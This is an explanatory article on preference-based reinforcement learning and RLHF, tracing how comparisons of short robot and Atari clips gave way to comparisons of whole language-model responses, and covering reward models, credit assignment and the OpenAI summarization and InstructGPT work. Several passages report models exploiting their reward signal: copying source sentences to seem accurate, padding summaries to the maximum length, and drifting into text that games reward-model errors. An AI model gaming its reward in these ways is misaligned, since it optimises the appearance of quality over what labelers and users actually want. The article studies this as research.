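# Short clips or whole responses: what people compare when they train AI with preferences

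## How a comparison becomes a reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an AI system from people's choices. A person picks the better of two samples of the system's behavior. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score behavior, and the system then learns to behave in ways that score higher. The method suits tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a rule for it. For language models, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

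Researchers training simulated robots and game players have often asked people to compare clips of a second or two, cut from a longer run. Companies training chatbots mostly ask people to compare complete answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The clip or answer being judged is the unit of comparison, and its size affects how much a model can learn from a single judgment.

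### Steps, clips and whole runs

Reinforcement learning cuts behavior into steps. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give the standard definitions. At every step the learner is in a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing, a probability for each action in each state. The formal name for this setting is a Markov decision process. Take a simulated robot learning to walk and a language model writing a sentence:

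| Term | Walking robot | Model writing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and speeds at this instant | The prompt and every token so far |
| Action | The force at each joint | The next token (a word or part of one) |
| Policy | A network that turns joint readings into forces | The language model itself |
| Trajectory | The whole run | The prompt and the complete response |
| Segment, or clip | Two seconds out of the run | A phrase or sentence out of the response |
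| Horizon | The number of steps in the run, say 1,000 | The number of tokens in the response |

A robot's next state depends on physics, but a language model's next state is just the old text plus one token, so it is certain once the model has picked that token.

A reward is a number attached to a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Engineers often shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Language models usually use γ = 1, which applies no discount. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score applies to the response as a whole, and there is no principled reason to count some tokens less than others.

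### From a choice to a number

A video game's score can serve as the reward, but there is no score for walking gracefully. Some early methods had people supply the ratings. In TAMER, which Zhang and colleagues describe, a trainer watches the learner and rates its individual actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked only for comparisons. They showed each labeler two short clips and allowed four answers: this one, that one, equally good, or impossible to compare. They discarded the pairs that labelers could not compare. Labelers never gave rewards to individual steps. The researchers inferred those rewards afterwards by training a reward model to find the numbers that best accounted for the labelers' choices.

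Accounting for a choice requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a labeler in effect adds up a hidden reward over each clip and favors the larger total, more reliably the larger the gap. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical tool from 1952 for paired comparisons, applied to sums:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(sum of r over A − sum of r over B)

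Here r is the reward model's number for one step, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This S-shaped curve turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. Chess ratings work similarly, using the difference in points between two players to predict who wins. The sum of the rewards in a clip is called its partial return. The formula has no discount, which assumes that labelers don't care when in the clip something good happens.

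Suppose the reward model currently gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and those of clip B rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The totals are 3 and 2, a difference of 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is logistic(1), about 0.73.

Now a labeler picks A. Training adjusts the rewards to make that choice more likely under the model, by reducing the loss −log P(A preferred to B). The slope of this loss is −0.27 for each step reward in A and +0.27 for each one in B, where 0.27 is 1 minus the predicted 0.73. So the update raises each reward in A by 0.27 times its step size and lowers each reward in B by the same amount. With a step size of 1, A's rewards become 1.27, 0.27 and 2.27, B's become 0.73, 0.73 and −0.27, and the prediction rises to 0.93. The worthless middle step of A gains as much as the good last one. In general, the change to each reward in A is the step size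 times the difference between the answer and the prediction, where the answer is 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for a tie. If the labeler had picked B, each reward in A would have dropped by 0.73, and a tie would have lowered it by 0.23.

That arithmetic holds when training can change each step's reward independently. A real reward model is a neural network. The same pull acts on each of its outputs, but training changes the network's weights, so the rewards of similar steps tend to rise and fall together.

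For whole responses the sum disappears:

P(response A preferred to response B) = logistic(score of A − score of B)

Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation at the last token into a single score. If two responses score 3 and 2, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is again 0.73. Training on that person's choice then adjusts two scores, compared with six in the clip example.

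### What one vote leaves open

A label gives information only about the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Rewards of 3, 0 and 0 for clip A would have produced the same 0.73, and so would 1, 1 and 1, or −10, 6 and 7. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four pairs of five-step clips. All four pairs have the same totals and the same label, but the good and bad steps fall in quite different places. The formula does not fix a zero point either. Adding 5 to the reward for every step of every clip changes no prediction, as long as the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues noted this and rescaled their rewards to average zero.

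Further clips help if they overlap. If clip C shares A's first two steps and ends with a step worth 0, the shared steps cancel when labelers compare A with C, so only the last steps count. If A wins 88% of many such comparisons, which is logistic(2), then A's last step is worth 2 more than C's, whatever the first two are worth. A clip that shares A's last two steps isolates the first one in the same way. Each comparison becomes an equation in the unknown step rewards, and a varied enough set of equations separates them. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) does this almost literally. It turns preferences between trajectories into estimated rewards for each state and action using Bayesian linear regression, which solves many noisy equations at once and tracks the remaining uncertainty.

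Exact overlaps are rare in practice. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the simulator to a chosen state, so their clips generally began in different places. The clips are still linked, because the reward model scores states and actions regardless of which clip they appear in. Nearly the same bent knee appears in hundreds of clips, with different steps around it each time, and gets nearly the same reward in all of them. This variety helps determine the reward for each step. If every clip were three steps long and came from one run, a pattern of +1, −1, 0 repeated along the run would add nothing to any clip's total, so it could not be detected from any number of labels.

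Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far comparisons can go in principle. They assumed unlimited labels from people who choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. If labelers compare fragments of every length, down to a single step against nothing at all, the data settle the reward of every possible step. If labelers compare only whole trajectories from the start, then even for the steps that a run can reach an ambiguity survives, which goes by the name of potential shaping. Choose a number Φ for each state, with the same value for all starting states and zero for final ones, and add

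γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward of each step. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for one term from the starting state, which is equal for all runs. In a text with no discounting, one could add 5 to the token that completes a certain half-sentence and take 5 off whichever token follows, and every finished response would keep its old total. A clip that stops at the half-sentence catches the +5 without the −5. That is why comparing fragments can settle what comparing whole runs cannot.

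The leftover ambiguity from potential shaping never changes which policy is best, though it can change how quickly a learner finds that policy. The assumptions are a bigger worry. The result for fragments needs labelers who make mistakes, because the rate of mistakes shows how far apart two clips are, whereas flawless choices would reveal only their order. Real data sets are also finite, and Skalse and colleagues doubt that real people follow such a formula exactly. Their theorems therefore give an upper limit on what a learner could extract.

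### Two credit-assignment problems

Researchers use the phrase "credit assignment" for two different jobs. One is reward decomposition, which divides a judgment about a whole run among its steps. Suppose a robot catches its foot on a ledge at step 40 and hits the ground at step 55, and a labeler prefers another run. Reward decomposition determines how much of the low total belongs to the stumble and how much to the fall. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) argue that reward learning methods need too much data and still produce mediocre reward functions because they neglect this question.

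Policy credit assignment starts once rewards exist. Suppose the reward model has put a penalty of 10 on step 55, when the robot was already falling. The mistake was the action at step 40, so the learning algorithm has to trace the penalty back to that step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms trace later rewards back to earlier actions, but they take the step rewards as given, so errors in dividing a clip's total reward among its steps carry over into the policy. Taranovic and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between how the reward model is trained and how it is used. Training tests it only on clip totals, while the policy update relies on its rewards for individual steps, which the labels barely constrain. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of most methods based on the Bradley–Terry model.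 Longer units make the division harder, a drawback that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses simulated labels on full trajectories, acknowledges and accepts in order to get labels closer to human judgment.

A reward model that gives a whole response a single score doesn't have to assign a value to each token. But the policy update must still change the probabilities of individual tokens, using only that score, a terminal reward given at the end. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that responses in early RLHF ran to about 500 tokens, while a model working through a hard competition problem may write 30,000 before its answer is marked right or wrong.

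### One action or many

The table above treats each token as an action, which makes writing a multi-step problem called the token-level decision process. A simpler framing is the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, acts once, receives one reward and stops. Here the prompt is the context and the entire response is the action, so there are no earlier steps to assign credit to. *From r to Q* (2024) sets out both framings for the same prompts and responses, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the bandit framing has the drawback of sparse feedback. The bandit framing suits a walking robot poorly, because each push changes the situation in which the robot makes the next one.

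The choice affects the training code. Lambert gives an example with two responses that score 3 and 1. The bandit-style calculation subtracts the average score from each, then assigns +1 to every token of the better response and −1 to every token of the worse one, regardless of how well each phrase is written. The token-level calculation needs a value function to give each token its own number.

A value function forecasts the return that the policy will collect from a given state onward. In Lambert's example, a response has a final reward of 0.73, and the forecast starts at 0.45, rises to 0.55 at the next token shown and ends at 0.73. The change in the forecast, plus any reward received on the way, estimates an action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average choice. The rise from 0.45 to 0.55 gives an advantage of 0.10. For the robot, a good forecast drops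 sharply when the foot catches the ledge, so actions near step 40 get the blame. But the forecast is learned and can be wrong, and Zhang reports that its quality for language models is still debated.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is a common algorithm for the update. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, and it limits how far a single batch of data can push these probabilities. If the limit is 20% and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it, PPO stops pushing that probability up once it passes 0.12.

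The KL penalty reduces the reward as the model drifts from its starting version. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token in a response, the training program subtracts the token's log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting model from its log-probability under the current model, then deducts a multiple of the difference from the reward. If a token's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69 times the multiplier. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, which can lead to repetitive or nonsensical text. Lambert calls it the most popular restraint of this kind in RLHF as of 2026, though many people who train reasoning models on checkable answers have switched it off. PPO usually applies the penalty to each token, so every token has its own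 value in the update even when the response received only a single score at the end. These per-token penalties measure drift and don't reflect labelers' opinions of particular words.

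## Clips of one or two seconds in robot simulations and Atari games

Before 2017, researchers often asked people to compare complete runs. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train robot swarms, where it is hard to write a reward for a single robot because the goal concerns the whole group. Their program demonstrated one run at a time, and an expert said only whether it was better than the best run so far. One test task was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to reach a hilltop, and a run could last 1,000 steps. A script stood in for the human expert and favored the run that reached the top sooner or came closer to it. After about 15 comparisons, the program performed as well as another method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

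Fifteen answers could be enough because the program described runs very coarsely. It sorted the car's sensor and motor readings into clusters and recorded the share of time each run spent in each cluster. A run's score was a weighted sum of these shares, so each weight worked like a reward for spending a step in its cluster. Comparisons of whole runs can therefore produce rewards for individual steps when the description of the runs is simple enough. A neural network that takes video frames as input could fit the same 15 answers in far more ways.

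Watching whole runs also takes time and attention. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained a real wheeled robot to approach another robot, acting as the experts themselves. After the robot drove for 80 time steps, the expert touched its front sensors for "better than the best so far" or its back sensors for "worse". In all five training runs, the robot reached the goal after five answers. But in one of them, the expert's third answer mistakenly favored a drive that had spent much less time at the goal, and the robot briefly learned the wrong thing. The paper warns that errors may become more likely when experts have to judge whole trajectories, and it proposes moving to short, well-focused pieces of behavior.

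*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) describes a trade-off in the length of demonstrations. Long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely. Short ones are easier for the viewer, but Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's 2012 method, which used them, had to start the learner in chosen states, so someone had to know in advance which situations were worth looking at.

Christiano and colleagues cut clips of one to two seconds from whatever the learner happened to be doing, without choosing the starting states. Compared with the whole-run experiments of 2012 and 2014, they collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than 10 times as much human time, so each answer took less than a tenth as long. Their tasks were also much harder. The earlier work used systems that could move in four independent ways and relied on hand-coded descriptions of behavior. The 2017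 robots could move in dozens of ways, and the programs playing Atari worked from the screen image.

### The training loop

Three processes ran at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to collect more of the reward predicted by the reward model. The second picked pairs of clips from the resulting runs and sent them to a labeler. The third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far, or to the latest 3,000 in the Atari games. Each process passed its results to the next, so the labelers kept seeing the policy's current behavior.

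To choose pairs, the researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. They also adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula to assume that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time. The chance of a mistake therefore never falls below 5%, whereas under the plain formula it shrinks toward zero as the gap in reward between two clips grows.

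Labeling was heaviest at the start. A quarter of the robot comparisons showed the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then fell, halving after the learner had taken two million steps. Labeling continued throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the table-tennis game Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. A script supplied the labels in that test, so human error wasn't the cause.

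Because clips started in different states, a labeler might see one robot in mid-stride and another already on its back. Labelers had written instructions to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. In the Atari games, they were to ignore how many lives a player had left or which level it had reached, and to treat a clip as average play if the player had died before it began. Labelers were therefore supposed to judge the reward inside the clip, but later research found that people often judge more than that.

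Christiano and colleagues also removed anything besides the labels that would reveal the goal. In the usual versions of these robot tasks, the run ends when the robot falls over, so the learner can infer that falling is bad. They let the run continue and instead put a penalty in the true reward, which the learner had to learn about from the labels. In the Atari games, they stopped signaling to the learner when it had lost a life or finished a game, and they blacked out the score. They also dropped a penalty on large joint forces from the robots' true reward, because forces aren't visible in a video.

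Preventing runs from ending early avoids another problem, which arises because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't set a zero point for rewards. Suppose a clumsy robot receives a reward of −0.1 per step. If it falls at step 50 and the run ends, its total is −5, but if it stumbles on to step 1,000, its total is −100, so it does better by falling. Adding 0.2 to the reward for every step would fit the labels equally well, but the totals would become +5 and +100, so the robot would do better by staying up. If every run lasts equally long, the addition raises every total by the same amount and doesn't change which behavior is best.

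### From a clip to a whole episode

The reward model scores one step at a time, using one observation and one action for the robots, or the last four video frames for the Atari games. Clips are used only during the model's training, when the training program adds up the rewards for each clip's steps to predict a labeler's choice. Afterwards, the model can score every step of a run of any length. The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.

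This works only if the value of a run is the sum of the values of its steps, and if each step's value can be judged from that step alone. If a robot has to touch a red post and then a blue one, touching the blue post has value only if the robot has already touched the red one. A clip that starts between the two doesn't show whether it has, and a reward model that scores each step separately couldn't use that information anyway. Christiano and colleagues noted that a network with memory could handle rewards that depend on earlier events, but they didn't use one in their experiments.

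Labelers also have to combine the moments of a clip roughly as the sum does. In the Reacher task, a robot arm must keep its tip close to a target. Labelers were instructed that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. If the reward were minus the distance, an arm at distance 0 and then 2 would tie with one that stayed at 1. If it were minus the squared distance, the totals would be −4 and −2, and the steady arm would win, as the instructions required.

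People didn't need to foresee what would happen after the clip, because the learning algorithm handled credit assignment, which means working out how earlier actions affect later rewards. A labeler may well prefer a clip in which a robot leans forward and speeds up, even if it falls three seconds later. As long as clips that show falls lose their comparisons, the algorithm can still learn that the lean was a mistake. The longest robot clips had 60 steps, but with the discount factor of 0.995 that the researchers used for robots, a reward 200 steps away still counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

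### How well it worked

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task has a known reward, which they hid from the learner and used to measure how well it did. They collected 700 human answers for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In parallel experiments, a script gave synthetic labels by always picking the clip with the higher true reward. The table compares the results with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

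| Task | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks | 700 synthetic | Nearly as good on all eight |
| Robot tasks | 1,400 synthetic | Slightly better |
| Robot tasks | 700 human | Usually a little below 700 synthetic labels, but clearly above them on one task |
| BeamRider, Pong | 3,300 synthetic | Equal or close |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Synthetic | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Synthetic | Never equal, though the learner improved a lot |
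| Qbert | 5,500 human | Never got past the first level |
| Enduro | 5,500 human | Better |

People took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. The 5,500 pairs contained 275,000 steps of play, about half a percent of the 50 million steps the learner took in each game.

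The researchers suggest that a learned reward can beat the true one because it may give credit earlier, by assigning positive values to behavior that usually leads to reward. People did better than the script on one robot task, Ant, a four-legged walker. The researchers told labelers to favor robots that stood upright, and this proved more useful than the true reward's hand-written bonus for staying upright.

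The results with human labels come from one training run per task, while those with synthetic labels average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. Small differences between the two could therefore be due to chance. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers provided the human labels.

The researchers also taught three behaviors for which no reward existed, again labeling the clips themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an AI playing the racing game Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300.

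### Choosing the length of a clip

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of clip length on the robot tasks by cutting the clips to a single frame. They kept the number of comparisons at 700 and used synthetic labels. The learners did much worse, and the researchers concluded that single frames would need significantly more comparisons to give the same results. They left out the Atari games, where the reward model needs four consecutive frames.

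A still image is no harder for a script to judge than a clip, so the drop must come from how much information each answer gives the reward model. One likely reason is that single frames cover far fewer steps. Seven hundred pairs of frames contain 1,400 steps, while 700 pairs of clips contain between 21,000 and 84,000.

Comparing clips also gives information about the size of rewards, which a policy needs to choose between one excellent step and several mediocre ones. Suppose there are three kinds of step, worth 0, 1 and 10. A judge who compares single frames and never errs reveals only their order, so rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would fit the answers equally well. If the judge instead compares a clip containing one 10 and two 0s with a clip of three 1s, the first clip wins by 10 to 3 in total reward. It would lose by 2 to 3 if the best step were worth only 2, so the judge's answer rules out rewards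 of 0, 1 and 2. Christiano and colleagues did not test how much each of these effects contributed.

Using clips also reduced ties. In games where points are rare, two random frames will usually both score zero, so the script can only label them equal. Longer clips are more likely to contain a point. The researchers reported that ties never made up a large majority of their data.

The researchers found that when people compared longer clips, the reward model learned clearly more from each comparison but clearly less from each frame watched. A two-second clip, for example, is more useful than a one-second clip, but less than twice as useful. The researchers gave no figures for this, and their published ablation covers only two lengths, a single frame and the standard clip.

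The researchers also found that people needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to pick the shortest length for which this was true.

An example with invented numbers shows why that is a sensible rule. Suppose that any clip of up to 1.5 seconds takes 4 seconds to judge, and that beyond this point the time grows in proportion to length, so that a 3-second clip takes 8 seconds. An hour of work then buys:

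| Clip length | Answers per hour | Seconds of footage per side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 900 | 450 |
| 1.5 seconds | 900 | 1,350 |
| 3 seconds | 450 | 1,350 |

Clips of 1.5 seconds work better than half-second clips because people give as many answers in the same time, and each answer about a longer clip is more useful. They also work better than 3-second clips because people get through the same amount of footage in the same time, and shorter clips are more useful per frame. The best length is the point at which longer clips start to take more time to judge, which depends on how quickly people can make sense of a scene.

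That point probably differs between tasks and between people. Zhang and colleagues call the choice of clip length an open problem, because shorter clips give more detailed feedback but require more frequent questions. They suggest letting trainers adjust the length as they work, or having the learner adapt it to the detail it needs. Christiano and colleagues used 25-step clips for all seven games.

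### Qbert and Enduro

Qbert may have needed longer clips. The player hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colors and avoiding enemies. With human labels, the learner never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. Their results with synthetic labels support this. When a script judged clips of the same length, the learner eventually came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the clips contained enough information, but people may not have been able to extract it. However, the human result comes from only one run, and it could also reflect inconsistency between labelers or uneven labeling schedules, which the researchers mention as general problems in their Atari data.

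In Enduro, human labels worked better than the script's synthetic labels. The player earns points by passing other cars, and a beginner who presses buttons at random hardly ever passes one. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore struggled. The learner with synthetic labels struggled too, because the script rated two clips as equal if neither showed a car being passed. Human labelers tended to reward any progress toward passing, such as catching up with the car ahead. With this feedback, the learner outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score. A different algorithm, DQN, did about as well as the learner with human labels, using only the score.

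The two games show that a short clip can keep a viewer from seeing what matters, and that a viewer can also see more in it than the official reward records. Synthetic labels capture neither effect. They can show how much information clips of a given length provide to the reward model, but not how well people can judge those clips.

### Later tests

An experiment from July 2026 varied clip length more directly. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot, MO-Cheetah, for two scripted teachers with conflicting preferences, one for speed and one for a slow gait that saves energy. Each teacher answered 300 questions about segments of 50, 35 or 1 steps, and the researchers repeated every condition five times.

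Agents trained with the shorter segments learned faster at first, but their progress leveled off after about 200,000 training steps. Agents trained with 50-step segments then overtook them and kept improving. The shorter segments may have helped early on because each label left the reward model with fewer steps to divide the total reward among. Adikari and colleagues suggest that longer segments later did better because they give more context for reward learning. The labels came from a script, which needs no context to add up rewards, so any benefit must have come from the information the labels gave the reward model.

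This result agrees with the 2017 finding that longer clips help more per clip, and it suggests that the advantage may take time to appear. It doesn't test the finding about frames, because Adikari and colleagues gave each length the same 300 questions, and 300 pairs of 50-step segments contain as many steps as 15,000 pairs of single steps. The result also comes from a single task, and the comparisons were made by scripts, which take no longer to judge a long segment than a short one.

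In another experiment on the same robot, the researchers kept the clips at 50 steps and changed how they picked the pairs. Choosing the pairs the reward model was most uncertain about worked only modestly better than choosing at random, and clip length had a larger effect. They also trained the robot with real human labels, which they supplied themselves. Each labeler answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, or less than nine seconds per answer. All of those clips had 50 steps, so the experiment with human labels did not test the effect of length.

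Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, measured how often people make mistakes when comparing clips. The researchers again did the labeling themselves. They watched pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, picked the better clip in each pair and compared their choices with the true reward. They labeled 60 pairs at each of several gaps between the clips' true returns, and they chose wrongly more often when the gap was smaller. They knew the tasks well, so newcomers might do worse.

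Mu and colleagues used one clip length throughout, but their result suggests another reason why very short clips are hard for people to compare. If one robot earns 0.02 more reward than another at every step, their totals differ by 1 after 50 steps but only 0.2 after 10. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a labeler would pick the better robot 73% of the time with the 50-step clips and 55% with the 10-step clips. A script that always picks the higher total would be right both times, so experiments that use one may understate how much people gain from longer clips. With whole runs, the totals may be far apart, but the viewer has to remember and weigh everything that happened, as the robot trainers found with their 80-step demonstrations.

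The same study found that picking pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, tends to select clips that are nearly equal. Suppose the models' estimates of the gap between two clips differ from the truth by up to 1 in either direction. If the true gap is 0, their predicted probabilities range from 0.27 to 0.73. If it is 4, they range only from 0.95 to 0.99. The models therefore disagree most about close pairs, which people also get wrong most often. This may help explain why choosing pairs by disagreement worked worse than choosing them at random on some tasks in the 2017 ablations.

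Mu and colleagues addressed this by having the robot first practice a range of distinct skills, then favoring pairs of clips that showed different skills and that the reward models were unsure about. They tested the method with a scripted labeler that answered at random whenever two runs had similar returns. On a walking robot that was learning to run, the script could tell the clips apart in 46% of the selected pairs, compared with 24% when pairs were selected only by how much the reward models disagreed. In a small test with human labelers, people's choices also matched the true reward more often on pairs selected by the new method. All the improvements in the robots' final performance came from experiments with scripted labels.

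## Whole continuations, summaries and chat answers

Translation researchers were training systems on judgments of complete texts before large language models existed. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) describes a setup in which a system received a sentence, produced a full translation and got one piece of feedback on it from a user. In this setup, called bandit structured prediction, the system treated the whole translation as a single action, however many words it had. Some experiments simulated the user. In 2017, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber used BLEU, an automatic score for translations, and added errors to imitate human raters.

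OpenAI applied the same unit of comparison to large language models in three systems between 2019 and 2022. The first wrote short continuations and summaries, the second wrote only summaries, and the third, InstructGPT, answered users' requests.

### The best of four

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They trained it to continue excerpts from books, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical detail, and to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. The continuations ran to 24 tokens and the summaries to 75, not much longer than the robot clips of 2017, which had lasted 15 to 60 steps. Unlike a clip, though, each response was everything the model wrote after the prompt.

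The researchers also cut each continuation at a period and each summary at a line break, so that the texts looked complete and were more natural to judge. During reinforcement learning, they gave a fixed score of −1 to any text without such an ending.

Labelers read the prompt and picked the best of four responses. Ziegler and colleagues chose four because a labeler has to read and understand the prompt anyway, and more options spread that effort over more comparisons. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10. But people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently, two good labelers often used the scale differently, and the ratings drifted as the model's output changed. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numerical ratings.

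The reward model gives each response one score, and the chance of a choice depends on all four:

P(labeler picks b) = e^(score of b) / (sum of e^score over the four responses)

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. With only two responses, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The predicted probabilities are 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. If the labeler picks the first response, training raises its score by 0.47 times the step size and lowers the others by 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07 times the step size. The tokens within a response don't get separate scores.

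For the two style tasks, 5,000 choices were enough. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy tone and 86% for vivid description, and 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. The labelers judged only style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model, to keep the text coherent and on topic.

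Summaries were harder. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They skipped greetings and other preamble, then copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. This made them accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per data set and found no false statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. But they chose the first three sentences of the source over the model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news.

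Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. They told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but gave no guidance on copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Some labelers may also have worked faster by using copying as a test of accuracy. A choice between whole summaries can't distinguish these cases, because a labeler who weighed every sentence and one who only looked for copied text would have chosen the same summary. The researchers didn't notice the problem in time to correct it.

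The labelers also disagreed a lot. When two of the researchers judged the same four texts, they picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two hired labelers agreed on 38% of the happy continuations and 46% of the Reddit summaries, while a researcher and a labeler agreed on 44% of the continuations and 38% of the summaries. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labelers.) Ziegler and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the task. A person may be sure whether a summary is accurate or covers the main points, but when all four summaries have some flaw, the labeler has to decide which flaw matters most, and honest people disagree about that.

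### Pairs of summaries

For the next system, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used pairs of Reddit summaries and put far more effort into the labeling. Labelers first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities. Then they read the post and marked on a 9-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labelers regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Guessing between two summaries would give 50% agreement, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for choosing the best of four.

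Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set of about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of labeler hours. Even 2,000 hours would be almost two minutes per comparison. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from a later OpenAI project, gives separate times for reading and comparing. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a book passage and 1.5 minutes for each comparison of its summaries. They usually made three comparisons per passage, so reading added about 0.8 minutes to each. The measured total, however, was 1.8 minutes per comparison. That is more than 20 times as long as the three to five seconds people had needed to compare robot clips.

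The loss was the Bradley–Terry loss for two scores. About 70% of the time, labelers preferred summaries by the trained policy, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to the ones the posters wrote themselves. According to OpenAI's post about the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models ended up writing the longest ones allowed. Correcting for length lowered the figure to 65%.

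The reward model also learned to favor longer summaries. The researchers asked labelers to improve existing summaries, then tested whether human judges and the reward model preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model and the human judges both favored it 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still favored it 76% of the time, but the reward model only about 65%. A single score for a whole summary combines length with accuracy, coverage and everything else that affects a vote.

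### Rankings of answers

InstructGPT extended the method to many kinds of requests, including questions, stories, summaries and dialogue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from customers of OpenAI's language model service. To collect comparisons faster, they had labelers rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then used every pair in each ranking as a comparison.

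Ranking four answers produces 6 pairs, and ranking nine produces 36. With 33,000 training prompts, that comes to between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Many of these pairs follow from others, since if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking contains at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 independent two-way comparisons could contain. Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs and processed those pairs together, so the reward model had to score each answer only once.

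Labelers who had worked on the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 77% for a separate group who had not worked on it. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### One score and many tokens

Ouyang and colleagues call their training setup a bandit environment, which means the entire answer is one action. But they updated the model with PPO, which treats each token as an action. Stiennon and colleagues had already used this combination, with each token as a time step and a reward model that scored only entire summaries.

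To connect the two, the training program makes a list with one reward per token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, describes the usual rule: the program subtracts a KL penalty, multiplied by β, from each token's reward and adds the reward model's score for the whole response to the last token's reward. *Back to Basics* (2024) notes that the last token is usually the marker that ends the text.

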